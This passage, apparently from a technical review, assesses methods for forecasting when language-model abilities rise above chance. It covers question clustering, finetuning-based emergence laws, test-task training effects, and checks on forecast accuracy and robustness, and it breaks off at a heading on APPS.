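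Each small model answered every question 100 times. To reduce noise, Xu and colleagues repeated this on the checkpoints just before and after it and averaged the three pass rates. A question's eight averages, ordered by model size, form a list of numbers that describes how it responds to scale. A clustering program then groups questions with similar lists, with at least ten questions in each cluster. To each cluster they fit

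accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*) × exp(−*aC*^(−*b*) − *c*)

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *a* and *b* set how accuracy grows with compute, and *c* allows for a ceiling below 100%. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, removing *g* raised the forecast error from 0.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

The clusters also make the formula more accurate. It assumes that a group's accuracy follows from its average loss, which is approximately true only when the questions are alike. Two questions with losses of 0.1 and 5 nats have an average pass rate of 46%, but a single question with their average loss would have a pass rate of 8%. Xu and colleagues forecast from compute rather than pretraining loss because smaller models in their runs could beat larger ones with the same loss, contrary to the rule that equal loss means equal scores.

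The method then discards every cluster whose fitted curve barely rises or has too low a ceiling. The researchers call the remaining questions the predictable subset, which made up about 53% of BBH, 77% of MATH and 94% of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A second curve converts accuracy on this subset into accuracy on the full benchmark. It maps 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%, and the researchers fit the rest to the small models and to one finished outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

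The table compares the results with those of other methods on eight benchmarks. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss to accuracy | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Exponential curve for the whole benchmark | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Pass rates for the whole benchmark | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Power law in several segments | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Clustering, without Qwen2-72B | 2.7 | 5.0 |
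| Clustering, with Qwen2-72B | 1.6 | 2.7 |

These results are strong for a 27-fold extrapolation, but the margin over the exponential curve is modest without the outside model, Qwen2-72B. That model is about the size of the target and scores within 6 points of it on every benchmark. Including it cut the error on MATH, where many of the hardest questions lie outside the predictable subset, from 4.0 to 0.8 points. Adding it to the exponential curve hardly changed that method's average error, so the gain depends on the clusters. But a forecaster predicting when the first model will beat chance has no such model to use.

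The 1.6-point figure may also be somewhat too low, because Xu and colleagues compared several clustering programs and formulas on the same 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary K-means clustering, for example, had an average error of 3.1 points. When they reused the clusters to predict the scores of a model with a different design (a mixture of experts that activates 32 billion parameters at a time), the average error was also 3.1 points and the largest was 8.1.

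Questions at chance level enter the forecast only indirectly. If no small model solves a question, Xu and colleagues remove it before clustering because "we cannot estimate when emergence will occur". With 300 attempts, this removes most questions that the best small model solves only once in a thousand tries. If small models get some answers right by guessing but don't improve, the filter on the fitted curves should remove the cluster. In both cases, the conversion from the subset to the full benchmark has to estimate the missing results by assuming that accuracy on these questions will rise with accuracy on the predictable ones, as it did for other models.

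That assumption is reasonable when models are already improving on most of a benchmark's questions and the rest are of the same kind. It becomes less reliable as the predictable subset shrinks. Xu and colleagues report unsatisfactory accuracy when the target model has around 10 billion parameters. In that case, the models available for clustering have about 2 billion parameters and fail many questions or have only just begun to solve them. They recommend PassUntil, the repeated-sampling method, for such cases. They also exclude multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, the format in which MMLU's threshold appears. If every question on a benchmark is still at chance, no cluster should pass the filter, and the method has nothing to extrapolate.

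## Finetuning small models to locate the threshold

When small models guess on every question of a benchmark, regrouping the questions cannot reveal a trend. Snell and colleagues instead finetuned the models on examples of the task and found that scores then rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models, than with few-shot prompting. More finetuning data moves the threshold to still weaker models. A model that only guesses when prompted may score well above chance after training on a few thousand examples, and the amount of data it needs is a clue to how far away its few-shot threshold is.

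### The shift in the OpenLLaMA models

Snell and colleagues finetuned checkpoints of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models on the full training data for each of four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA), then plotted each checkpoint's score against its pretraining loss before finetuning. Like the few-shot scores, the finetuned scores were flat at first and then rose, but the rise began at a higher loss. Because models of different sizes score alike at the same loss, a forecaster can measure this shift using only checkpoints of the smallest model.

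MMLU has no ordinary training set, so the researchers finetuned the models on the test questions and scored them on the validation questions. For GSM8K, they trained the models to write out a worked solution before the answer. Finetuning on CoLA's full training data moved the threshold so far that even the earliest checkpoint had passed it.

They then finetuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random subsets of the data. The smaller the subset, the closer the threshold stayed to its few-shot position.

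### Which kinds of training move the threshold

Full finetuning adjusts every parameter in the network. To find out how much of that is necessary, Snell and colleagues tried methods that train fewer parameters on MMLU. One was LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, these are a single column and a single row, so a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix needs 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Rank-1 LoRA moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning did, and higher ranks made little difference.

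Prefix tuning improved the models that were already above the threshold but did not move the threshold. This method keeps the network fixed and learns artificial inputs, eight tokens long in these experiments, that go in front of the prompt. Using five solved examples in the prompt rather than none had no meaningful effect on the threshold either.

The difference seems to come from changing the model's own weights rather than from the number of trainable values. The small network that generated the prefix had more than 260,000 weights in its first layer alone. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a model can recover up to half of the improvement from full finetuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%.

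Snell and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously. Their attempts to give prefix tuning more capacity made training unstable, so a better-trained prefix might have had a larger effect. They also suggest that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might move the threshold, although five did not.

### From finetuned models to a few-shot forecast

The forecasting method rests on a three-step argument:

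1. The threshold moves smoothly as the amount of finetuning data changes.
2. Few-shot prompting is the low-data end of the same curve.
3. A forecaster who measures the threshold at several larger amounts of data can therefore follow the curve back to the few-shot threshold.

If this is right, a forecaster can avoid the identification problem by fitting a curve to the same models' finetuned scores, which rise above chance.

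### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues describe the movement of the threshold with a formula they call an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

*D* is the number of finetuning examples, *E*(*D*) is the threshold in nats, and *k*, *a* and *C* are fitted constants. *C* is the threshold at *D* = 1, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. The constants *k* and *a* set how fast the threshold changes as *D* increases. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it only rescales *k*.

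The law replaces the fixed threshold in the curve that defines the point of emergence:

score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is again the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the floor and *A* is the slope above the threshold. To forecast the few-shot threshold, Snell and colleagues set *D* to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which was five to seven on the four benchmarks.

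Suppose that on a four-option test the law has *k* = 0.0005, *a* = 3 and *C* = 1.85, with natural logarithms, and that *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.25. These numbers are invented. The table gives the expected scores of three checkpoints with different pretraining losses.

| Examples (*D*) | Threshold (nats) | Score at loss 2.2 | Score at loss 2.0 | Score at loss 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (few-shot prompt) | 1.852 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
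| 100 | 1.899 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 300 | 1.943 | 25% | 25% | 29.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.015 | 25% | 26.5% | 36.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.241 | 29.1% | 49.1% | 59.1% |

The checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 is 0.241 nats below the threshold for finetuning with 10,000 examples, so it scores 24.1 points above 25%, or 49.1%. With 1,000 examples, it is only 0.015 nats below the threshold, and with five examples, it has not reached the threshold.

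A forecaster with these three checkpoints sees no rise in the first two rows, so the estimate of 1.852 nats has to come from the other rows. The row for 300 examples is especially valuable because it is the closest to the few-shot end that still shows a rise, although only for the best checkpoint.

### Fitting the law

A forecaster observes scores, not thresholds. One option would be to estimate a threshold for each amount of data and then fit the law to the estimates. But with 300 examples in the table, only one checkpoint has risen, which is too little to determine both a threshold and a slope. Snell and colleagues therefore fit all the constants together, choosing the values that minimise

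Σ *wᵢ* × (observed scoreᵢ − predicted scoreᵢ)²

The sum is over the finetuning runs. Each run's weight *wᵢ* is inversely proportional to its number of examples, so a run on 500 examples counts twenty times as much as one on 10,000. This makes the fit follow the data most closely near the few-shot end, where the forecast lies.

Joint fitting assumes that the slope *A* is the same for every amount of data. If it isn't, the fit will misplace some thresholds. In the worked example, a score of 29.3% after 300 examples implies a threshold of 1.943 nats if the slope is 1, but 1.986 if the slope is 0.5.

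The forecaster can also include the few-shot scores of the small models. They are all at chance, but they count against any curve that puts the few-shot threshold at a loss these models have clearly passed. This creates a complication, because finetuning also raises the floor. A finetuned model quickly learns simple regularities such as the most common answer, and the fit could mistake this for progress on the task. Snell and colleagues therefore add an optional constant Δ:

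score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B* + Δ × *I*

*I* is 1 for finetuned models and 0 for prompted ones. In tests, the offset improved forecasts only slightly. Using log *D* rather than *D* in the power law mattered more, and generally gave better forecasts.

A fit with this many constants can settle on a poor solution, so they first scored about 3.8 million combinations of starting values on a grid. They then ran a standard optimiser from each of the best 100,000 and kept the best result.

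To express uncertainty, they drew 100,000 sets of constants at random, with the chance of drawing a set proportional to

exp(−fitting error / *T*)

Each set implies a few-shot threshold, and together these thresholds form a probability distribution. The temperature *T* stands in for the amount of noise in the scores, and a higher *T* gives a wider distribution. The sampler was unstable without tuning, so Snell and colleagues tried values of *T* from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁹ and took the largest one that kept the distribution centred on the best fit. Because they chose *T* this way rather than by measuring the noise, a 90% interval from this distribution may not contain the true threshold 90% of the time.

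As a check, they refitted the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). The intervals were mostly similar, but the range for the APPS forecast widened from about 250–500 billion parameters to 225–830 billion.

### The procedure in practice

A forecaster who wants to repeat this on a new task would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose a prompt and scoring rule, and confirm that all the small models score at chance with few-shot prompting.
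2. Take at least six checkpoints, spaced fairly evenly through one pretraining run, and measure the loss of each on the same text.
3. Finetune every checkpoint on the full training data. If even the earliest one ends up well past the threshold, add earlier checkpoints, because a fit needs some scores on the floor.
4. Finetune again on a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, until no checkpoint rises above chance. Add intermediate sizes near that limit, which often lies at a few hundred examples.
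5. Draw two random subsets of each size, since an unlucky subset can distort the threshold.
6. Set aside a tenth of the training data to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop each run.
7. Fit the law to all the runs together, set *D* to the number of prompt examples, and sample the constants to get a distribution.

Fitting the curve for one amount of data takes at least three checkpoints, because the curve has a floor, a slope and a threshold to estimate. Extra checkpoints and duplicate subsets reduce noise. Leaving out the smallest subsets ruined some of Snell and colleagues' forecasts, but on other tasks far fewer runs would have been enough.

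The table shows how much finetuning the main forecasts involved. Each checkpoint had one run on each of two subsets per data fraction and one run on the full data, which gives the number of runs.

| Benchmark | Checkpoints | Smallest fraction of the data | Finetuning runs | Prompt examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 | 1/16 | 78 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1/32 | 104 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 1/32 | 153 | 7 |
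| CoLA | 9 | 1/128 | 189 | 5 |

These are short runs on a small model, so the whole set takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. The researchers used a few further runs to choose the settings. On some small CoLA subsets, scores kept improving after the model had begun to overfit (its loss on new examples was getting worse), so the researchers stopped those runs at the best validation score instead of the lowest loss. The threshold for a given *D* therefore depends partly on how the forecaster finetunes, and the procedure should be settled before looking at the results.

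### Does the threshold move smoothly?

The argument for the method assumes that the curve has no jumps between a few hundred examples and a handful. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe a simple model of learning in which it would have one. Suppose a task involves *n* equally common concepts, and a learner must see at least one example of each before it can generalise. The expected number of examples it needs is

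*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

and its progress accelerates as it nears full coverage.

If each of MMLU's 57 subjects were such a concept, covering all of them would take about 264 examples on average. The smallest MMLU subset that Snell and colleagues used had about 880 questions, so their runs would have missed a sudden change at 264. The jump may well be small or absent, because real subjects overlap and a language model has already learned a lot in pretraining. Donoway and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration. But the forecast has to extrapolate below the smallest subset, and it assumes that the curve stays smooth there.

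Learning the answer format could also bend the curve. In another of their illustrations, a model learns the format from the first few examples and the skill much later. A law fitted to the later stage would miss the quick early gains.

### Is a prompt a small amount of finetuning?

Setting *D* to 5 treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to five finetuning examples. This is questionable because prompting changes no weights, and the prefix tuning experiments suggest that the threshold moves because the weights change. Going from zero to five prompt examples also had no visible effect, and the law can't represent a prompt with no examples because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

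A weaker reading of the assumption avoids most of this difficulty. The few-shot threshold may be the limit that the finetuned threshold approaches as the amount of finetuning data shrinks, whether or not prompt examples count as training. In the worked example, the threshold is 1.850 nats at *D* = 1 and 1.852 at *D* = 5, so counting the five prompt examples makes no practical difference. Snell and colleagues also tried setting *D* to 1 and to two and ten times the number of prompt examples. Their forecasts changed little, though they were generally best with the actual number.

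That robustness shows only that the exact value of *D* matters little under the fitted law. When the exponent *a* is well above 1, the curve is nearly flat at small *D*, so the forecast would barely move even if prompting and finetuning were unrelated. Showing that a prompted model behaves like one finetuned on very little data requires comparing forecasts with true thresholds.

### How far back the curve must go

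On MMLU, the finetuning data ranged from about 880 to 14,079 questions, a factor of 16. To reach a prompt with five examples, the forecaster must extrapolate from 880 examples down to five, a further factor of 176. Suppose the worked example's law is true and the forecaster has data over the same range. The next table compares that law with laws that have other exponents, each adjusted to match it exactly at 880 and 14,079 examples.

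| Exponent *a* | Largest difference from the true law between 880 and 14,079 examples (nats) | Threshold at *D* = 5 | Threshold at *D* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With a slope of 1, a difference of 0.012 nats changes a score by 1.2 percentage points, which is about the standard error on a test of 1,500 questions. Dozens of runs would reduce this noise, though random differences between the runs add more. Yet the few-shot thresholds predicted by the laws with exponents 2 and 3 differ by 0.11 nats, slightly more than the 0.1-nat error that Snell and colleagues allow in a successful forecast.

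The table also shows why the smallest subsets should get the most weight. At 100 examples, the threshold would be 1.90 nats under the true law and 1.85 under the law with exponent 2, a gap four times as large as any within the original range. Weak checkpoints can't be used to measure the threshold there, because they all score at chance with so little data. Better forecasts therefore need checkpoints closer to the threshold, which limits how far ahead the method can predict.

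### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same shift in a much wider range of models. Their 56 pretrained models came from many families and had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They mainly studied what they call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a type of test when designing a model's training, for example by adding question-answering data to the pretraining text. This differs from leaking the test questions themselves, and they consider it legitimate or at least unavoidable.

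At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gaps shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant. Most of the newer models' advantage on these two tests seems to come from earlier training on the task. On two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the most difficult MATH problems, a smaller gap remained after finetuning, perhaps because the finetuning data resembled those tests less closely.

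To see how this affects emergence, they tested the older models at several points during finetuning. At each point they fitted a curve that stays at chance up to some level of pretraining compute and then rises with the logarithm of that compute. They also fitted a straight line and recorded how much of the variation in scores it explained (*R*²).

| Benchmark | Finetuning examples | Threshold (FLOP) | *R*² of the straight line |
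|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

The MMLU threshold fell 23-fold and the GSM8K threshold 17-fold. These results support the basic finding in ways the OpenLLaMA experiments could not. They cover many model families and measure scale in compute rather than loss. The MMLU training questions also came from other benchmarks, so the shift can't be due to facts learned from MMLU's own questions.

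The support for a smooth law is less clear. On MMLU, going from 6,400 to 16,000 examples cut the threshold fivefold, while going from 16,000 to 64,000 only halved it. Some of this unevenness is probably noise from mixing model families with different pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not try to extrapolate back to zero examples, and their smallest finetuning set is far larger than the few hundred examples that matter most for the emergence law.

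Their results also show that MMLU's threshold partly measures whether a model has learned to answer by choosing a letter. When they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, the newer models no longer beat the older ones. When they rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as questions with lettered options, a threshold appeared at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, though neither benchmark had one in its usual format. This threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score. Small models often have knowledge they have not learned to turn into a choice of letter, and some strongly favour the letter A.

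A forecast can be wrong if the developer changes the pretraining mixture between the small models and the large one. Adding question-answering data to the large model's mixture in effect gives that model some finetuning before anyone prompts it. In the worked example, pretraining data equivalent to 1,000 task examples would raise the few-shot threshold from 1.852 to about 2.015 nats, so the ability would appear earlier than forecast. If the small models had trained on the same mixture, their finetuned scores would reflect the added data, and the fit could partly account for it.

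Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest forecasting the finetuned score itself when the developer intends to build a specialist model. The forecaster finetunes models of every size on the same data and extends a trend that has already begun to rise, which avoids the long extrapolation to a five-example prompt. But the forecast applies only to finetuned models, and a general-purpose model might still fail the task when prompted.

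### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might reveal an ability that the small model already has but doesn't show when prompted, or it might speed up the learning of an ability that a larger model would acquire in pretraining. The method is easier to justify if finetuning mostly reveals an existing ability, because the finetuned score then measures how much of that ability the small model has, and a somewhat better model would plausibly show it with only a prompt. If finetuning mostly teaches the ability, the score measures how quickly the model learns from examples, which may not predict what a larger model will learn in pretraining.

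Initial test scores can't separate these cases, since a hidden ability and a missing one both look like guessing. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure based on how much a model has to learn from the finetuning data. They call it excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*_test)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the answer to the *i*-th example just before it trains on that example, and *L*_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total from nats to bits. When the labels are random, there is nothing general to learn, so the expected EDL is zero.

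Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 1.39 nats, and both end finetuning with a loss of 0.3. The first stays at 1.39 for ten examples, then drops straight to 0.3, so its EDL is about 16 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 780 bits. Their scores before and after finetuning are the same, but the first probably only had to learn what the task was, while the second had to learn how to do it.

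Experiments in *Bits That Count* have since found this kind of difference. Revealing an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and a single example sometimes unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. The two cases produced distinct EDL patterns across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

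Finetuning can evidently bring out knowledge a model already has and teach it new facts at the same time. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue. The model learned all the pairs for which it had shown some hidden knowledge beforehand, and it stopped gaining new ones by the tenth pass through the data. It learned only 60% of the other pairs and was still acquiring them up to the twentieth pass.

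Evidence from inside the networks supports the view that finetuning reveals abilities a model already has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into how networks compute their answers, cites a finding by Prakash and colleagues that finetuning works mainly by strengthening existing circuits rather than building new ones. The success of rank-1 LoRA also supports this view, because such a restricted change leaves less room to add new skills. The survey still lists predicting what finetuning can bring out of a model as an unsolved problem.

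Five solved examples in a prompt contain far more than a few bits, so if a few bits can unlock a hidden ability, it is odd that the examples do not. Perhaps they fail because weak models are poor at using information in a prompt. If so, the few-shot threshold would depend partly on when models learn to follow examples, as the results with lettered options suggest, and the finetuned threshold would be of little help in predicting when that happens.

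The mix of revealing and teaching probably changes with the amount of data. A few hundred examples may mostly reveal what the model can already do, while tens of thousands can also teach it facts and methods. The emergence law fits one smooth curve to both, so runs dominated by teaching could distort the forecast for prompted models, since a prompt teaches very little. Weighting the fit towards small subsets reduces this risk. A forecaster could also calculate the EDL of each run and check whether the forecast changes without the runs that look like teaching. This adds almost no work, because it needs only the losses from the first pass through the data and the final loss on held-out examples.

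Snell and colleagues expect the method to be weakest on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. Finetuning on limited data can quickly improve one narrow skill but often does little for a model's general capabilities. A small model might then stay at chance after finetuning even if a slightly larger one could do the task, and the forecaster would have no shift to measure.

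## How accurate the finetuning forecasts are and how far ahead they reach

Snell and colleagues tested the emergence law by forecasting thresholds that they could check. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA V1 model, whose few-shot scores stay near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. They fitted the true thresholds to the few-shot scores of that model and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which rise above chance on all four benchmarks before the end of their training. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, close enough to count as successes.

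| Benchmark | Forecast (nats) | True threshold (nats) | Error (nats) | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | too early |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | too early |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | too early |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | too late |

Loss falls during training, so a forecast above the true loss threshold predicts emergence too early. Among the largest Llama 2 models, a 0.1-nat change in loss corresponded to a 2.6-fold change in parameter count. If the same relationship holds here, the CoLA error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in parameter count, and the CommonsenseQA error to a difference of about 3%.

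The GSM8K result is weaker than it looks because three of the eight small checkpoints used to fit the law were already past the true threshold that the law was meant to predict.

### Comparing the law with a guess

The four true thresholds lie between 1.814 and 1.984 nats, a narrower range than the 0.2-nat window the success criterion accepts. Guessing 1.9 nats for every benchmark would therefore have succeeded on all four. This makes the criterion a weak test of a forecasting method, even though nobody could have known to pick 1.9 in advance.

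A fairer baseline is to predict each benchmark's threshold as the average of the other three. Snell and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the figures below are calculated from the thresholds in their tables.

| Benchmark | Average of the other three (nats) | Error of this guess | Error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.825 | 0.159 | 0.022 |
| MMLU | 1.881 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.877 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
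| CoLA | 1.875 | 0.042 | 0.064 |

The guess succeeds on three of the four benchmarks and is more accurate than the law on CoLA. The law has a lower average error, 0.03 nats against 0.08, but much of that advantage comes from GSM8K, the benchmark on which its data included checkpoints past the threshold. The other three thresholds lie within 0.019 nats of one another, which is less than the law's error on either MMLU or CoLA. Someone who knew one of the three could have forecast the other two about as well as the law did, or better.

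This baseline needs the larger models' results on other benchmarks, which a forecaster with only small models would not have, so it can't replace the law. But it does show that forecasting to within 0.1 nats on these benchmarks is weak evidence of skill.

One baseline that needs only small models is to guess that emergence is just about to happen, with the threshold at the loss of the best small checkpoint. That checkpoint had passed the GSM8K threshold but none of the others, so its loss must be between 1.833 and 1.984 nats. If it was between 1.884 and 1.914, this guess would also have succeeded on all four benchmarks. The law would then be useful mainly for forecasts made further ahead, when emergence is not about to happen.

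The forecasts may also look more accurate than they are because Snell and colleagues compared versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks they used to judge the final one. With so few benchmarks, the best-scoring version will usually owe some of its success to luck. A better test would settle the formula first and then try it on new benchmarks. The paper's closest test to this is a forecast for MMLU with a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, which was accurate to within 0.01 nats.

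### Whether the intervals contain the truth

Each forecast came with two versions of its 90% interval, one from sampling the law's constants and one from bootstrapping.

| Benchmark | Sampling interval (nats) | Bootstrap interval (nats) | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.813–2.003 | 1.978–2.036 | 1.984 |
| MMLU | 1.825–1.869 | 1.818–1.871 | 1.814 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.781–1.843 | 1.723–1.863 | 1.827 |
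| CoLA | 1.712–1.804 | 1.738–1.798 | 1.833 |

Both methods' intervals miss the true threshold on MMLU, where it came later than predicted, and on CoLA, where it came earlier. If the intervals were accurate and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. This suggests that the intervals are inaccurate but doesn't establish it, especially as the four forecasts share many of the same checkpoints. The true thresholds are also estimates, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. MMLU's is only 0.011 nats outside the sampling interval, so a small error in the estimate could account for that miss. CoLA's miss, at 0.029 nats, is harder to explain this way.

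The best single forecast for GSM8K, 2.006 nats, falls just outside its own 90% sampling interval, which ends at 2.003 nats. Most of the sampled thresholds lie at lower losses, in a long tail towards later emergence.

Intervals like these are probably too narrow because they account for uncertainty in the law's constants but not for the risk that the law has the wrong shape. A forecaster would be wise to widen them, though four benchmarks are too few to determine by how much.

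### Measuring the lead

To find out how early a forecast could succeed, Snell and colleagues withheld the latest small checkpoints, first one, then two, and so on up to four, and refitted the law to the rest. The lead is the compute of the first checkpoint past the true threshold, divided by the compute of the most-trained checkpoint left in the fit. The longest successful leads were:

- 4.3 times the compute on MMLU
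- 3.9 times on GSM8K
- 2.3 times on CoLA
- 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA

The table gives the error of every forecast in this test, with its lead in brackets. The errors and the four leads above come from the paper. The other leads are calculated from the number of training tokens, because compute is proportional to tokens for a model of fixed size.

| Checkpoints withheld | Tokens seen by the last one used | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
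|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion | 0.022 (0.8×) | 0.041 (2.7×) | 0.003 (1.9×) | 0.064 (1.9×) |
| 1 | 839 billion | 0.069 (1.0×) | 0.043 (3.2×) | 0.985 (2.3×) | 0.026 (2.3×) |
| 2 | 629 billion | 0.087 (1.3×) | 0.076 (4.3×) | 0.102 (3.0×) | 0.165 (3.1×) |
| 3 | 419 billion | 0.110 (2.0×) | 0.664 (6.5×) | 0.616 (4.5×) | 2.217 (4.6×) |
| 4 | 210 billion | 0.044 (3.9×) | 2.308 (13×) | 0.581 (9.0×) | 1.039 (9.2×) |

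Different fits gave the smallest errors and the longest leads. On MMLU, the error was 0.041 nats for a forecast made 2.7-fold ahead and 0.076 nats for one made 4.3-fold ahead. Only three of the eleven forecasts with a lead of threefold or more succeeded, and none succeeded beyond 4.3-fold.

GSM8K's lead of 3.9 depends on disregarding one failed forecast. The error grew steadily as the researchers withheld one, two and three checkpoints, reaching 0.110 nats at three, just over the 0.1-nat limit. It then fell to 0.044 when they withheld a fourth. They attribute the failure to noise, which is plausible because the error was so close to the limit, but the success at four could equally be luck. Stopping at the first failure would cut the lead to 1.3.

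The last three checkpoints of the GSM8K run were past the true threshold, so the fits with none, one or two checkpoints withheld all included at least one of them. Only the last two GSM8K forecasts used only checkpoints below the threshold, and one of those forecasts failed. The first small checkpoint past the threshold had trained on 629 billion tokens, three times as many as the last checkpoint in the successful fit. Measured strictly, to that first checkpoint, the lead would therefore be 3.0 instead of 3.9.

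Withholding checkpoints also leaves less data for fitting the law, so the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. MMLU had only six checkpoints, so withholding three left the bare minimum for a fit, and withholding four left too few. Forecasts that far ahead might work better with more checkpoints from early in the run. But a shortage of checkpoints can't explain the drop on CommonsenseQA, where the error jumped from 0.003 to 0.985 nats with eight of the nine checkpoints still available.

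The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* says that the method can only make predictions within a fourfold range of scale. Fourfold was the best result, though, and on two of the four benchmarks the range was about half that. Forecasters can't tell how far ahead the method works on a given benchmark until a larger model has beaten chance. If a forecast puts the threshold at twice today's compute, they therefore can't know whether the fit is reliable that far ahead.

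### How much the forecasts depend on the data

Snell and colleagues also refitted the law after removing other parts of the data, such as the smallest or largest finetuning subsets. In the most revealing check, they used only one of the two random samples of each subset size. The table gives the resulting forecast errors.

| Benchmark | First sample only | Second sample only | Both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
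| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| MMLU | 0.244 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.557 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| CoLA | 0.179 | 0.034 | 0.064 |

The law succeeds on all four benchmarks with the second sample but fails on three with the first, even though the checkpoints, the formula and the amount of data are the same and only the choice of training examples differs. Someone who had drawn only one sample would not have known whether it was a good one.

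The other checks gave equally uneven results. Removing the three smallest subset sizes reduced the errors on GSM8K and MMLU to 0.005 and 0.001 nats but raised those on CommonsenseQA and CoLA to 0.988 and 1.513. Removing the two largest sizes hardly affected GSM8K or CoLA but raised the MMLU error to 1.017. When less data gives a better forecast, the improvement is mostly luck, and CommonsenseQA's low error of 0.003 with the full data is probably mostly luck too.

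The paper's tables cover 71 refits with some data removed, including those that measured how far ahead the forecasts reach. By a count from those tables, 26 refits missed by more than 0.1 nats: 2 on GSM8K, 5 on MMLU, 10 on CommonsenseQA and 9 on CoLA. The full procedure used more data and succeeded each time, but these misses make it less certain that it would succeed again with new random subsets.

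Some of the failures would be easy to spot. The error on CommonsenseQA was 1.557 nats, so the forecast was a loss of either about 0.27 or about 3.38. No model in the series has a loss anywhere near as low as 0.27, and the small checkpoints had all gone below 3.38 while still scoring at chance. An error of 0.2 nats is more dangerous because the forecast still looks reasonable.

The intervals were of little use for spotting these failures. In 21 of the 26 failed fits, the method almost ruled out the right answer, with at least 95% of the sampled thresholds also more than 0.1 nats from the truth. On CommonsenseQA with one checkpoint withheld, for example, 95% were at least 0.858 nats away.

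Forecasters can partly protect themselves by running the same checks. They can refit the law without one sample, one subset size or one checkpoint, which requires no new finetuning and no knowledge of the true threshold. If the resulting forecasts vary by much more than 0.1 nats, the full fit deserves little trust. These checks would have raised a warning on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the two benchmarks with the shortest leads, and a much weaker one on GSM8K.

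### The forecast for APPS

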